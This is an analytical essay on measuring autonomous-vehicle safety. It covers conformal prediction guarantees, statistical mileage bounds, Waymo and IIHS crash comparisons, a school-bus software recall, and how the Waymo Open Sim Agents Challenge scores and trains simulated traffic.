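Here e_t is 1 if prediction t was a miss and 0 if it wasn't, and η is the step size. With η = 0.5 m and α = 0.1, the circle grows by 45 cm after each miss and shrinks by 5 cm after each success. It stays the same size on average only if one prediction in ten is a miss. If misses become more frequent, the circle grows on average until the miss rate falls back to one in ten.

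This holds for any data, even data chosen by an adversary. If no error can exceed B, and the starting radius is between zero and B, the number of misses differs from its target by at most (B + η)/η. With B = 30 m, that limit is 61, so 10,000 predictions will include between 939 and 1,061 misses.

However, the guarantee covers only the total number of misses. All 1,000 or so could happen at crowded crossings. A method that drew an infinitely large circle nine times out of ten, and no circle the tenth time, would also meet the target but would be useless. The circle also grows only after a miss, which may be too late to protect the pedestrian.

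Gui and colleagues show that the long-run guarantee can also make individual predictions worse. Over 10,000 predictions, even a perfectly chosen radius would produce 1,000 misses, give or take about 30, by chance. To force the total closer to 1,000, a rule has to keep making the circle too large or too small, even when nothing on the road has changed. They prove that a method can avoid this added error, apart from a constant factor, if the permitted deviation in the miss rate shrinks no faster than 1/√T over T predictions, but not if it shrinks faster.

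### Dietterich and Manheim on the open world

Tom Dietterich's objection to David Manheim's proposal for provably safe cars is about cases that are new to the model and that no calibration set contains. He considers measuring uncertainty in familiar conditions a solved problem, and conformal prediction a good example of a solution.

A car can act cautiously around something new only if it detects that the thing is new. Software that does this compares the network's internal representation of a scene with its representations of familiar scenes. If the network represents a new kind of vehicle exactly as it represents a bicycle, the software can't tell them apart. Dietterich believes nobody can guarantee that this won't happen. He concludes that "safety in an open world cannot be proved", because a proof would need perfect knowledge of what the model doesn't know.

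Manheim agreed, but denied that this affects his narrower claim about cars that don't cause accidents. He drew a comparison with software security, where programmers can prove that code is free of certain bugs. The proof is useful even though a criminal can still trick an employee into revealing a password. Demanding that it cover the employee too would only delay work that can succeed.

Dietterich is right that no theorem covers an open world. Conformal prediction, for example, assumes exchangeability, which rules out new kinds of cases. But a proof needs less than he asks for, because a car can avoid an object without knowing what it is. Certified control, for instance, only needs lidar to show that the road is empty. The car could also assume a maximum speed for an unfamiliar animal at the roadside, as RSS does for hidden pedestrians, with the same trade-off between caution and making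 progress.

Manheim is right that a conditional guarantee is still possible, since the theorems about braking and following hold whatever new vehicles appear. His comparison with software is weaker, because the proof about the code assumes nothing about the employee, whereas the proof about the car assumes that the network has detected what is in front of it. If the network misses an overturned lorry because none appeared in its training data, the car drives into the lorry, and under RSS the car is to blame. The narrower claim, which leaves out other people's mistakes, therefore still has the problem of unfamiliar objects.

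Dietterich also argued that a safe design isn't enough, and that companies have to keep looking for anomalies and near misses once a system is in use. Conformal prediction at least lets them count how often its predictions are wrong. If circles calibrated to miss 10% of pedestrians miss 20 of the first 100 in winter, the engineers should recalibrate, because the chance of a result that bad would be only about 1 in 500 if the miss rate hadn't changed. But they would learn this only after the car had passed 100 pedestrians with circles that were too small.

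## How many miles does statistical proof take, and what do the miles show so far?

The main evidence that driverless cars are safe comes from counting their crashes. As with conformal prediction, the rarer a failure is, the more cases it takes to show that its rate is low. American drivers cover about 92 million miles for every road death.

### The arithmetic of a clean record

Suppose a car has probability λ of a fatal crash in any given mile. The chance that it drives n miles without one is (1 − λ)ⁿ, which for small λ is very nearly e^(−λn). When λn = 3, this chance is about 5%. A higher rate would make a clean record less likely still, so n miles without a fatal crash show with 95% confidence that

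λ < 3/n

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, compares self-driving cars with American drivers, who had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to drive that far.

A single death along the way raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two deaths raise it to about 578 million. Even a car with a fifth of the human death rate would average 0.6 deaths in 275 million miles, so it would have only a 55% chance of completing them without one.

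Showing a modest improvement over human drivers takes far more miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that measuring a death rate close to that of human drivers to within 20% takes about 8.8 billion miles, or about 96 deaths. By their method, showing that a car is 20% safer than human drivers takes about 5 billion miles. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 55 deaths and the car about 44, a difference barely large enough to rule out chance. Even if the car really is 20% safer, it would cause more than 44 deaths about half the time, and the test would fail. Raising the chance of success to 80% takes about 11 billion miles.

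Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not demonstrate safety before the cars went on sale. That is still true, but Waymo has since accumulated miles while carrying paying passengers. It had driven just over 220 million miles by the end of March 2026, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026), and 271 million by the end of June. At that pace, driving 275 million miles would take about 16 months, and 5 billion would take about 25 years.

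### Fatal crashes that were somebody else's fault

The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) describes three fatal crashes involving a Waymo. In San Francisco, an empty Waymo was one of at least six vehicles in a collision that killed one person. In Arizona, a motorcyclist hit a Waymo, fell into the road and died. In Dallas, a Waymo was one of the vehicles in a crash that killed a pedestrian. Waymo didn't appear to be at fault in any of them.

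The human rate of 1.09 includes every death, whoever was to blame. It includes people killed when a drunk driver hit a sober one, and the total mileage includes the sober driver's miles. Counting only the deaths a robotaxi causes could leave out all three deaths and allow the 3/n bound, but leaving out blameless crashes for the robotaxi alone would make it look safer than it is. Nobody has reliable figures for removing such crashes from the human rate. Waymo calls fault a legal question and counts every crash, which is the right choice for a comparison.

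Counting this way also measures how well a car avoids crashes caused by other people's mistakes, which a proof based on RSS leaves out. But a few crashes the car could never have avoided can make up most of a small total. When Understanding AI reviewed Waymo's 45 most serious crashes over several months, the crash most clearly Waymo's fault happened because a wheel came off.

The result also depends on whether one counts deaths, crashes or vehicles in crashes. The website Driverless Future objects that RAND's rate counts deaths, although one crash can kill several people. Counting fatal crashes instead would raise the 275 million miles to about 300 million. A company's record shows how often one of its cars is in a crash, and most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Waymo gives the example of two cars that each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but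 each driver has had a crash after 100 miles, so a robotaxi's rate should be compared with one crash per 100 miles.

### Waymo's own figures

Waymo's online safety hub covers 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo estimates how many crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The counts below are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences, and the intervals do not include uncertainty in the human crash rate.

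| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

The headline 95% figure is therefore based on about three crashes, two in San Francisco and one in Phoenix. The fatal crashes in San Francisco and Arizona are probably among them.

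The human rates come from police reports and state mileage data. Waymo's Kristofer Kusano told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that his team restricts them to similar vehicles, surface streets rather than freeways, and the areas where Waymo operates. The team then adjusts for where in each city the cars drive. Suppose human drivers have four crashes per million miles in a city centre and one in the suburbs, and do 80% of their driving in the suburbs. They average 1.6 crashes per million miles. If Waymo does 80% of its driving in the centre, the fair benchmark is 3.4, the rate human drivers would average on Waymo's mix of streets.

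The self-driving fleet has had no serious crashes in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta. This is strong evidence in Los Angeles, where human drivers would have had about ten. The evidence is weaker in Atlanta, where human drivers would have had only about two, because a fleet no better than human drivers would have a 15% chance of having none.

The miles since December are a useful new test. An earlier edition of Waymo's hub, with data through December 2025, reported 35 fewer serious crashes than expected, a 92% reduction, which also implies a count of about three. Since then, the expected number has risen by about 20, while Waymo's count hasn't changed. But Waymo classifies a crash as serious only once it has the police report, so the count for the latest months may be incomplete.

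Nearly half of the remaining injury crashes, 88 of 183, are rear-end collisions. Waymo reduced these by 48%, compared with 96% for crashes at intersections. Waymo's hub doesn't show how often its car was the one in front.

### An independent count

In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, published its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint not yet peer-reviewed. The comparison used crashes from 2021 to 2024 that companies reported to the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

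These reports include scrapes that an ordinary driver wouldn't report to the police. Teoh and colleagues removed duplicates, which cut 1,692 records to 977 incidents, and then excluded anything that wasn't a crash on a public road with the automation engaged. They read the descriptions of the remaining 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They counted 159 as reportable because their answer was "yes" or "maybe". Waymo cars without a driver accounted for 64 of the 159, over about 50 million miles.

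Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was therefore 68% lower, with a 95% interval from 60% to 75%. The researchers judged that Waymo's car was, or may have been, the main contributor in 10 of its 64 crashes.

The table compares the two studies by city. All rates are per million miles, with Waymo's first and the human rate second.

| Area | Waymo's study: injury crashes | IIHS study: police-reportable crashes |
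|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 v 1.95 (−71%) | 1.10 v 4.63 (−76%) |
| San Francisco | 0.67 v 6.71 (−90%) | 1.56 v 2.40 (−35%) |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 v 2.49 (−65%) | 1.16 v 4.01 (−71%) |
| Austin | 0.52 v 3.25 (−84%) | 3.60 v 3.48 (+3%) |
| Atlanta | 0.81 v 6.44 (−87%) | not included |
| All | 0.67 v 3.77 (−82%) | 1.28 v 4.06 (−68%) |

The Austin result in the IIHS study means very little because it comes from two crashes in 555,000 miles. The true crash rate there could have been anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times the human rate.

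San Francisco has Waymo's largest reduction in one study and, apart from Austin, its smallest in the other. The IIHS figure is based on 25 crashes and is compatible with a reduction of anywhere from about 4% to 58%. The studies also use very different human rates for injury crashes, 6.71 in Waymo's and 1.27 in the IIHS's. Waymo's adjustment for crashes that people don't report explains part of the gap, but without it Waymo's rate would still be about 4.6. Most of the remaining gap presumably comes from geography, because the IIHS study covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo gives the most weight to the busy streets its cars use.

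Waymo's choice seems fairer in principle, since its cars did most of their San Francisco driving in the city itself, but it makes the result depend heavily on the adjustment. Comparing Waymo's 0.67 with the lower figure of 1.27 would give a reduction of 47% instead of 90%. That comparison would be too harsh, because Waymo's count includes minor injuries that the police may never hear about. Waymo does better in both comparisons, but the size of its lead in San Francisco is much less certain than it appears from the 90% figure alone.

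The IIHS study has few crashes of any particular type. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, but that figure is based on only two crashes. Other drivers ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often, though the interval for that figure just includes no difference. These crashes matter because a car that brakes without reason is more likely to be hit from behind. The study had only three crashes with cyclists and one with a pedestrian, too few to show anything. Waymo's larger dataset has 9 injury crashes with cyclists where human drivers would have had 65, and 7 with pedestrians where they would have had 93.

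### Objections to the figures

Waymo collects the data, chooses the method and employs most of the people who wrote the papers behind it. However, journals have peer-reviewed those papers, federal rules require the crash reports, and anyone can download Waymo's files and repeat the calculation. The IIHS study is an outside check, but Teoh and colleagues had to use mileage and crash descriptions from Waymo, and Teoh and Kidd have co-written guidelines for such studies with Waymo researchers.

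Companies sometimes misreport crashes. NHTSA took action against Cruise, a robotaxi company then owned by General Motors, for failing to fully report a crash in which its car dragged a pedestrian. But only extensive concealment would overturn Waymo's result. If Waymo had hidden ten serious crashes, the reduction would still be about 78%.

Human drivers leave many crashes unreported. Waymo assumes that the police never hear about 32% of injury crashes, so it divides the police-reported rate by 0.68. The 32% is a national estimate and may be wrong for a particular city. Without the correction, the overall reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no correction for serious-injury or airbag crashes, so it probably understates its reductions in those. Teoh and colleagues avoid the estimate by judging for themselves whether people would report each crash to the police.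 Their judgements seem cautious, because the federal reports mentioned the police in only 68% of the crashes that they were confident people would report.

Changes in reporting rules can also distort trends. The Los Angeles Times reports that Waymo's crashes fell from about 57 per million miles in 2023 to fewer than six in 2026. But in June 2025 NHTSA stopped requiring reports of many trivial incidents, so these figures don't show how much of the fall is due to better driving.

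The average human driver is also a fairly low standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. A car that matches it may still drive worse than an attentive person. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, made a stricter comparison that included drivers of recent-model cars. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent-model cars. This suggests newer cars explain little of the difference. Attentive drivers would be a harder test, but Waymo says the mileage data for that comparison don't exist.

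Both studies also leave out freeways, and none of the five areas gets much snow. The human rates come from the same areas, so the comparison is reasonably fair for those conditions, but it doesn't cover others. Even in those conditions, Waymo seems to have done more of its driving on slow streets. In the IIHS data, 48% of its crashes happened on roads with a limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Robotaxis may also do more of their driving at night, which could explain why a larger share of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark (41% against 27%), a difference that TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes as surprising. Neither study has the mileage by time of day needed to check this.

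Robotaxis also spend much of their time empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. Of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS study, 31 had nobody inside. This accounts for some of the reduction in injuries, but it can't explain the fall in airbag deployments, because Waymo's airbags go off even when the car is empty.

There are still too few miles to judge deaths, as Waymo accepts, but Teoh and colleagues' data allow a rough estimate. On surface streets in the cities they studied, human drivers were in fatal crashes about 2.2 times per 100 million miles. This is higher than RAND's 1.09, partly because it counts every vehicle in a crash. At that rate, human drivers would have had about six fatal crashes in Waymo's 271 million miles. If Waymo had two, those in San Francisco and Arizona, a fleet no better than human drivers would have two or fewer about 6% of the time. This suggests fewer deaths than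 with human drivers, but it falls just short of the usual 5% standard, and a third fatal crash would weaken the evidence considerably.

The most serious difficulty for a learned driving system is that its software keeps changing. Waymo's figures combine every version since September 2020 as if they were a single driver. Waymo replies that most of the miles are recent, that studies of automatic emergency braking also pool several manufacturers' systems, and that dividing the data would leave too few crashes to analyse. These points are reasonable, but a passenger rides in only the latest version. If a new release tripled the rate of serious crashes, it would average 0.6 of these crashes in its first month, over about 17 million miles, instead of 0.2. The most likely number would be zero in both cases, so Waymo has to approve each release on other evidence, such as simulation.

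### The school-bus recall

In 2025 one of Waymo's releases introduced a fault of this kind. American drivers must stop for a school bus flashing its red lights and wait until they stop flashing. Waymo's cars would stop but then drive on too early.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains the cause. Waymo had designed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, which include school buses. The release of 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes determined that a car waiting for a bus was in the bus's way and should move. Neither feature was obviously dangerous by itself, and the design for priority vehicles had not caused this problem before the prediction method changed.

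In the incident that led NHTSA to open an investigation, a Waymo stopped, then drove around the front of a bus and down its other side while students were getting off. The Austin school district wrote that another Waymo had passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road, according to Government Technology. CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software* reports that police counted at least 20 cases. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November and announced a recall in December.

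No car hit anyone, so the fault added nothing to the crash rates above. That is little reassurance, because by the zero-failure bound, 20 illegal passes without a collision show only that the chance of a collision per pass is below about 14%.

The fault probably wouldn't have been detectable from crash rates, even if a car had hit a child. The release was in wide use for about seven weeks before the fix, when Waymo was driving about two million miles a week. At its usual rate, Waymo would have had about nine injury crashes in that time, and a tenth crash wouldn't have stood out in the statistics. Waymo found the problem by monitoring its cars and investigating a rise in one specific kind of event.

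The fix didn't end the problem. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal accident investigators, describes a Waymo that stopped for a school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026. The car sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Five human drivers illegally passed the same bus.

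Human drivers may well pass stopped school buses more often than Waymo's cars did, and Waymo's safety board looked at human rates before deciding on the recall. But human drivers don't all develop the same fault at once, as thousands of cars running the same software can after an update. Such a fault can also concentrate the risk on one group, such as children getting off a bus. The safety engineer Phil Koopman argues in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), a mailing-list discussion, that these "risk hot-spots" and negligent driving matter as well as the overall failure rate.

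Waymo's 2026 problems with floodwater and freeway construction zones fit the same pattern. The floodwater problem led to a recall of 3,791 driving systems, according to NHTSA (2026), and the construction zone problem led to a recall of almost 3,900 robotaxis, according to TechSpot. Waymo's published comparison leaves out freeways, so it would not have included a crash in one of those construction zones.

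### What other companies publish

IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that companies must report crashes to NHTSA but not mileage, and that only Waymo voluntarily discloses enough mileage to calculate a comparable crash rate. Cruise's driverless cars, for example, had 32 police-reportable crashes in San Francisco before the company stopped operating them in October 2023. Their rate was 2.0 per million miles, slightly below the human rate, if they drove 16 million miles there, but 8.0, more than three times the human rate, if they drove 4 million.

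Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had 10 police-reportable crashes in the IIHS data, including those that happened while a human was supervising. According to the Los Angeles Times, Zoox has had 18 reported crashes in California so far in 2026. Without the mileage, neither number shows whether Zoox's cars are safe.

The IIHS data end in December 2024, before Tesla began its robotaxi service, so the study has no crash rate for Tesla's robotaxis. Any comparison would also have to account for the hours they drive. According to the Los Angeles Times, Tesla at first stopped its Austin service at 10 p.m. each night, and later at 11 p.m., while it worked on detecting pets in the dark. Human crash rates are generally higher late at night, so comparing a service that stops before then with a human average for the whole day would make the service look safer than it is. Crash figures for Teslas with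 a supervising driver can't replace the missing rate, because they reflect the driver's interventions as well as the software.

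## What does a realism metric measure?

Crash rates take too long to show whether a new release is safe, so companies also test it in simulation. This helps only if the simulated traffic behaves like real traffic. A realism metric measures how closely simulated behaviour or sensor data matches data recorded from real driving.

The simplest way to simulate traffic is to replay a recording. Suppose a test car drove down a street at 10 m/s with another car 15 m behind it. In the replay, new software brakes the test car at 5 m/s² for a pedestrian and stops it after two seconds. The car behind repeats its recorded motion, so half a second later it hits the stationary test car at full speed. A real driver would almost certainly have braked. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) points out that replays make other drivers look far more aggressive than they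 are.

Replay tends to produce crashes that wouldn't happen on the road, whereas simulated cars that follow simple rules tend to hide crashes that would. Many simulators use the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and its distance to the car in front. Montali and colleagues consider cars that follow such rules too accommodating, so a test car that cuts in sharply may avoid a crash every time. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, add that these rules reproduce the overall flow of traffic but not the variety among individual drivers.

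Developers want simulated road users that fall in between and react to the test car about as people would. The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge (WOSAC), a public benchmark that Waymo launched in 2023, scores simulated road users for realism.

### The task

Each WOSAC scene comes from Waymo's recordings. Entrants get a map and about one second of history, with the position and heading of every vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian recorded ten times a second. They must produce 32 eight-second continuations of the scene, called rollouts, each with up to 128 road users. The test set has about 44,500 scenes, so a full entry contains about 1.4 million rollouts.

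A rollout contains only boxes moving on a map, with no camera images or lidar data. It leaves out road users who first appear after the simulation starts, so someone can emerge from behind a parked van only if the recording car had detected them before the simulation started.

Entrants have to simulate the self-driving car as well, but with a separate model. Waymo's *Sim Agents*, the challenge's rules page, states the requirement as a formula, which in simplified notation is

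p(scene) = ∏ π(car's next position | past) × q(everyone else's next positions | past)

The product runs over all 80 steps. At each step, the car's model π and the traffic model q both use everything that has happened so far, but neither uses the other's choice for that step. Waymo wants to be able to replace π with a new version of its driving software without changing the traffic model. If one model planned everyone's eight seconds together, the other drivers could start making way for the car before it had done anything.

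The rule also excludes generating complete futures and replacing those that contain a collision, as one team did in 2023. Montali and colleagues warn that this can remove crashes the self-driving car caused, which makes the car look safer than it is.

Entrants send Waymo only the finished positions, so in 2023 its staff had to read each team's report to check whether the entry followed the rules. Entrants also supply the models for both the car and the surrounding traffic, so the benchmark never tests their traffic with an unfamiliar car. Montali and colleagues list such a test as useful future work.

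### What WOSAC compares

WOSAC doesn't compare whole scenes directly. It calculates ten features of each road user's behaviour, in three groups:

| Group | Features | Share of total score |
|---|---|---|
| Motion | speed, acceleration, turning speed, turning acceleration | 20% |
| Interaction | collision, distance to the nearest object, time to collision | 45% (collision alone 25%) |
| Map | leaving the road, distance to the road's edge, running a red light | 35% (leaving the road alone 25%) |

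Time to collision is how long a vehicle would take to hit the one ahead if both kept their speeds. Waymo added the red-light feature in 2025.

*How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, by Daphne Cornelisse, gives the shares for motion, collision and leaving the road. The 45% and 35% are inferred from published results, whose group scores add up to the published totals with these weights. The original weights, from 2023, were different. Collision and leaving the road each counted for about 18% of the total, twice as much as each of the other seven features.

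### From 32 rollouts to one score

Waymo has only one recorded future for each history. A driver who slowed at a junction might just as easily have carried on, but the recording can't show how likely each was. A simulator can produce any number of futures, so WOSAC uses the 32 rollouts to estimate how probable each kind of behaviour is in the simulator. It then looks up the probability of what really happened, which is the likelihood of the recorded future.

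Collision is the easiest feature to follow. For each rollout, WOSAC records whether each road user hit anything at any point. Suppose a cyclist didn't collide in the recording but collides in 8 of 32 rollouts. The other 24 match the recording, so the likelihood is 24/32 = 0.75. If the cyclist had collided in the recording, the likelihood would have been 8/32 = 0.25. WOSAC adds a small constant to each count so that an outcome missing from all 32 rollouts doesn't get a probability of zero, but this barely changes the result here.

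Collision makes up 25% of the total score, so in a scene with only this cyclist, the eight collisions lower the score by 0.25 × (1 − 0.75), or about 0.06, for example from 0.80 to 0.74. With the 2023 weights, the loss would have been about 0.045. Cornelisse tested the extreme case by adding a collision to each of 32 exact copies of recorded driving. The score fell from 0.82 to 0.57, losing the full 0.25 allotted to collision.

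Features such as speed change throughout a rollout, and descriptions of WOSAC differ on how it handles this. According to Waymo's rules page, the estimate is made "at each step for each object", which would mean 80 separate estimates of a car's speed, each from 32 values. Montali and colleagues say they treat the steps as independent samples, so that a simulated driver doesn't have to brake at exactly the same moment as the real one. Cornelisse, who studied the code, describes a single histogram for each road user that pools all steps of all rollouts, or about 2,560 values.

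Published results suggest that the metric pools time steps instead of making a separate estimate for each one. Montali and colleagues scored an entry made of 32 exact copies of each recorded future. All 32 copies have the right speed at every step, so separate estimates would give a likelihood close to 1. The copies scored 0.561 for speed and 0.330 for acceleration.

A simple case shows why. Suppose a car drives at 10 m/s for four seconds and then stands at a red light for four. In 32 exact copies, half of the pooled speeds are 10 m/s and half are zero, so each recorded speed has a probability of 0.5. WOSAC combines the steps like this:

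m = exp((1/T) Σ log pₜ)

Here pₜ is the probability of the speed recorded at step t, and T is the number of steps. The result, m, is the geometric mean of these probabilities, a kind of average, and it is 0.5 for the exact copies. If the simulated car drives for six seconds and waits for two, the probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25, and m falls to 0.43. But a car that waits for four seconds and then drives for four also gets 0.5. For most features, WOSAC measures how much of each behaviour occurs in the eight seconds, not when it occurs.

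The last step is a weighted mean of the features for each scene, followed by a plain average over all scenes.

### Why likelihood rather than a crash count?

Almost every earlier study of simulated road users measured how often they collided, but a simulator can get a perfect collision rate by keeping everyone still. Realistic simulated traffic has near misses and crashes about as often as real traffic does. Montali and colleagues note that some drivers are distracted, and that a poor driving system ought to crash into some of them in simulation.

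Another option is to measure how far each simulated path lies from the recorded one. This penalises a simulated driver who sensibly turns left where the real one went straight on. Distance and the realism score also rank simulators differently. The positions simulated by MVTE, the 2023 winner, were on average 3.9 m from the recorded ones. Those from a rival, MTR+++, were only 2.1 m away on average, but its realism score was lower, at 0.608 against MVTE's 0.645.

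A simulator scores higher on a likelihood metric if it produces a realistic range of futures. When Montali and colleagues tested one prediction model, it scored 0.338 with 32 copies of its most probable future and 0.421 with 32 varied futures.

The theoretical argument for using likelihood is that its average *logarithm* over many scenes is highest when the simulated probabilities equal the real ones. This argument only partly applies to WOSAC, which averages logarithms over time but plain likelihoods over scenes. Suppose that in one type of scene, 10% of drivers leave the road to enter a driveway, and nothing in the history shows which ones will. A simulator in which drivers leave the road in 10% of rollouts has an average likelihood of 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. A simulator in which they never leave the road gets 0.90, although it is less realistic. Averaging logarithms would rank the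 first simulator higher. So for rare yes-or-no events, WOSAC can favour a simulator that always produces the most common outcome.

### What counts as a good score?

The scores make sense only alongside the version of the metric that produced them:

| Simulator | Version | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Random positions | 2023 | 0.155 |
| Everyone keeps the same speed and heading | 2023 | 0.287 |
| MVTE (learned, 2023 winner) | 2023 | 0.645 |
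| Exact copies of the recording | 2023 | 0.722 |
| SUMO (rule-based) | 2024 | 0.653 |
| MVTE again | 2024 | 0.730 |
| SMART (learned) | 2024 | 0.751 |
| SMART-R1 (learned) | 2025 | 0.786 |

MVTE's score rose by 0.085 between versions, mostly or entirely because Waymo changed the metric. In 2024 Waymo began using smoother estimates of speed and acceleration and replaced square-cornered boxes with rounded shapes when checking for collisions. Anyone who compared MVTE's original 0.645 with the 0.653 scored by SUMO, a rule-based simulator, would wrongly conclude that SUMO was better.

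The 2024 figures come from Liang (2025), *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators*. SUMO is a long-established traffic simulator, and Liang's version has fewer than 100 adjustable values, while SMART has about 8 million. Liang notes that SUMO reaches 87% of SMART's score, but this percentage makes the two seem closer than they are, because even random driving scores well above zero. But SUMO also needs each vehicle's route, which WOSAC doesn't supply, so Liang had to guess the routes. Liang also had to convert Waymo's maps into a format that has no driveways. Some of SUMO's shortfall presumably comes from those steps rather than from its driving rules.

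*Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Pei, Shi and Shen, 2025) reports that SMART-R1 ranked first on the 2025 leaderboard when its developers submitted it. Pooling keeps even a perfect copy's score below 1, so SMART-R1's score of 0.786 doesn't mean that its traffic is 78.6% realistic. The leading entries have similar scores, and Cornelisse found that a score of 0.72 would have ranked 35th of 36.

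A score is better understood by comparing it with the scores of a random simulator and an exact copy of the recordings on the same scenes. PufferDrive's *Waymo Open Sim Agent Challenge (WOSAC) benchmark*, part of an open-source driving simulator, makes this comparison on 229 scenes chosen because their recordings contain no false collisions. These scores aren't comparable with those on Waymo's leaderboard, because PufferDrive gives its simulated road users a destination.

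| Simulator | Motion | Interaction | Map | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.214 | 0.657 | 0.408 | 0.485 |
| Trained by self-play | 0.319 | 0.789 | 0.938 | 0.737 |
| Small SMART model, fine-tuned | 0.534 | 0.830 | 0.949 | 0.805 |
| Exact copies of the recording | 0.606 | 0.846 | 0.961 | 0.832 |

The fine-tuned SMART model scores 92% of the way from random driving to an exact match with human driving. The self-play model, which learned by trial and error in traffic made up of copies of itself, scores 73% of the way. Its motion score is closer to random driving than to human driving, but its total is respectable because it mostly stays on the road and avoids collisions, and motion counts for only 20% of the total.

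Eight seconds is also a short test. On the 2024 version, a learned simulator called TrafficBots v1.5 scored 0.699, well above SUMO. When Liang ran both for 60 seconds, TrafficBots had a collision rate of 25%, compared with 0.5% for SUMO.

Longer simulations need extra measures too, because road users come and go. *Long-term Traffic Simulation via Structured Autoregressive Modeling* (2026) compares how many enter and leave the scene in simulated and real traffic. Likelihood worked badly for this because it wrongly gave the highest scores to scenes that nobody entered, so the paper instead uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures the difference between two distributions and is zero when they are identical.

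### How developers train simulated road users

Most leading entries work much like a language model, except that they learn to predict each road user's next movement instead of the next word in a text. SMART, for example, cuts recorded paths into short pieces and groups similar pieces to form a fixed vocabulary of movements, which might include "straight on at 10 m/s" and "slow down while turning slightly left".

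At each step, the network takes in the map, each road user's past movements and the positions of the others, and gives every movement in the vocabulary a probability. Training raises the probability of the movement the real road user made. The error for one prediction is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave that movement, so the error is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 0.11 when p is 0.9. To simulate traffic, the network picks a movement at random according to the probabilities, updates the scene and repeats.

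This first stage of training is open-loop, meaning that every prediction starts from a recorded position. Small errors can therefore add up once the model runs in a simulation. Montali and colleagues measured the effect with a prediction model trained only on recordings. It scored 0.575 when it made a new plan twice a second, and 0.338 when it did so ten times a second and relied more often on its own output. MVTE and its simpler variant MVTA were the only 2023 entries trained in closed loop.

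Developers now usually add a second, closed-loop stage of training. In a method called CAT-K, the model generates its own rollout. At each step, the software takes the K movements to which the model assigns the highest probability and selects the one that ends nearest the recorded path. Suppose a simulated car has drifted 30 cm to the left. The recording doesn't show what to do from there, but one of the K movements will steer slightly right, and training on that movement teaches the model to recover.

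Similar methods work for diffusion models, which start from random noise and refine it into paths for all road users at once. *ECoSim* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) generates eight candidate futures at each planning step, continues with the one closest to the recording, and trains on it. The goal is to let engineers control the traffic, for example by sketching a path for one car. Sketches and other instructions also raised WOSAC scores by 0.02 to 0.03, but the team derived the instructions for that test from the recorded future, which gave the model part of the answer.

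The third stage of SMART-R1's training uses the WOSAC score itself as the reward. The model generates a rollout, and the software calculates its realism score and subtracts a fixed threshold of 0.77. A positive result, such as +0.02 for a score of 0.79, makes the rollout's movements more probable in future, and a negative result makes them less probable. A penalty keeps the model from moving too far from its earlier behaviour. Pei and colleagues then repeat the CAT-K stage, because training on a reward can make a model forget what it learned from recordings. They report that this sequence works better than either kind of fine-tuning alone.

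Training on the score makes it weaker evidence of realism, since a model can improve on those ten features without becoming more realistic in other ways. The score can also fall when safety improves. In *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) used hand-written rules to steer a model trained with CAT-K away from bad movements. This lowered its collision rate from 4.7% to 4.2%, but also lowered its realism score from 0.7647 to 0.7611.

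Wang and colleagues also identify a flaw in the recordings. Suppose a driver brakes for an obstacle that a lorry hides from the recording car's sensors. The recording shows a car braking for no visible reason, and a model trained on it may learn to do the same. To correct this, they add a second network that checks each proposed movement against the simulated scene, where nothing is hidden. They report 31.2% fewer collisions and 33.2% fewer traffic violations, without retraining the original model.

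### Camera and lidar data

WOSAC takes perception as given, and Rahmani and colleagues' survey also leaves out simulated sensors. A camera-based end-to-end model can't take a map of moving boxes as input. To test it in closed loop, a simulator has to generate what the cameras and lidar would record, which requires different measures of realism.

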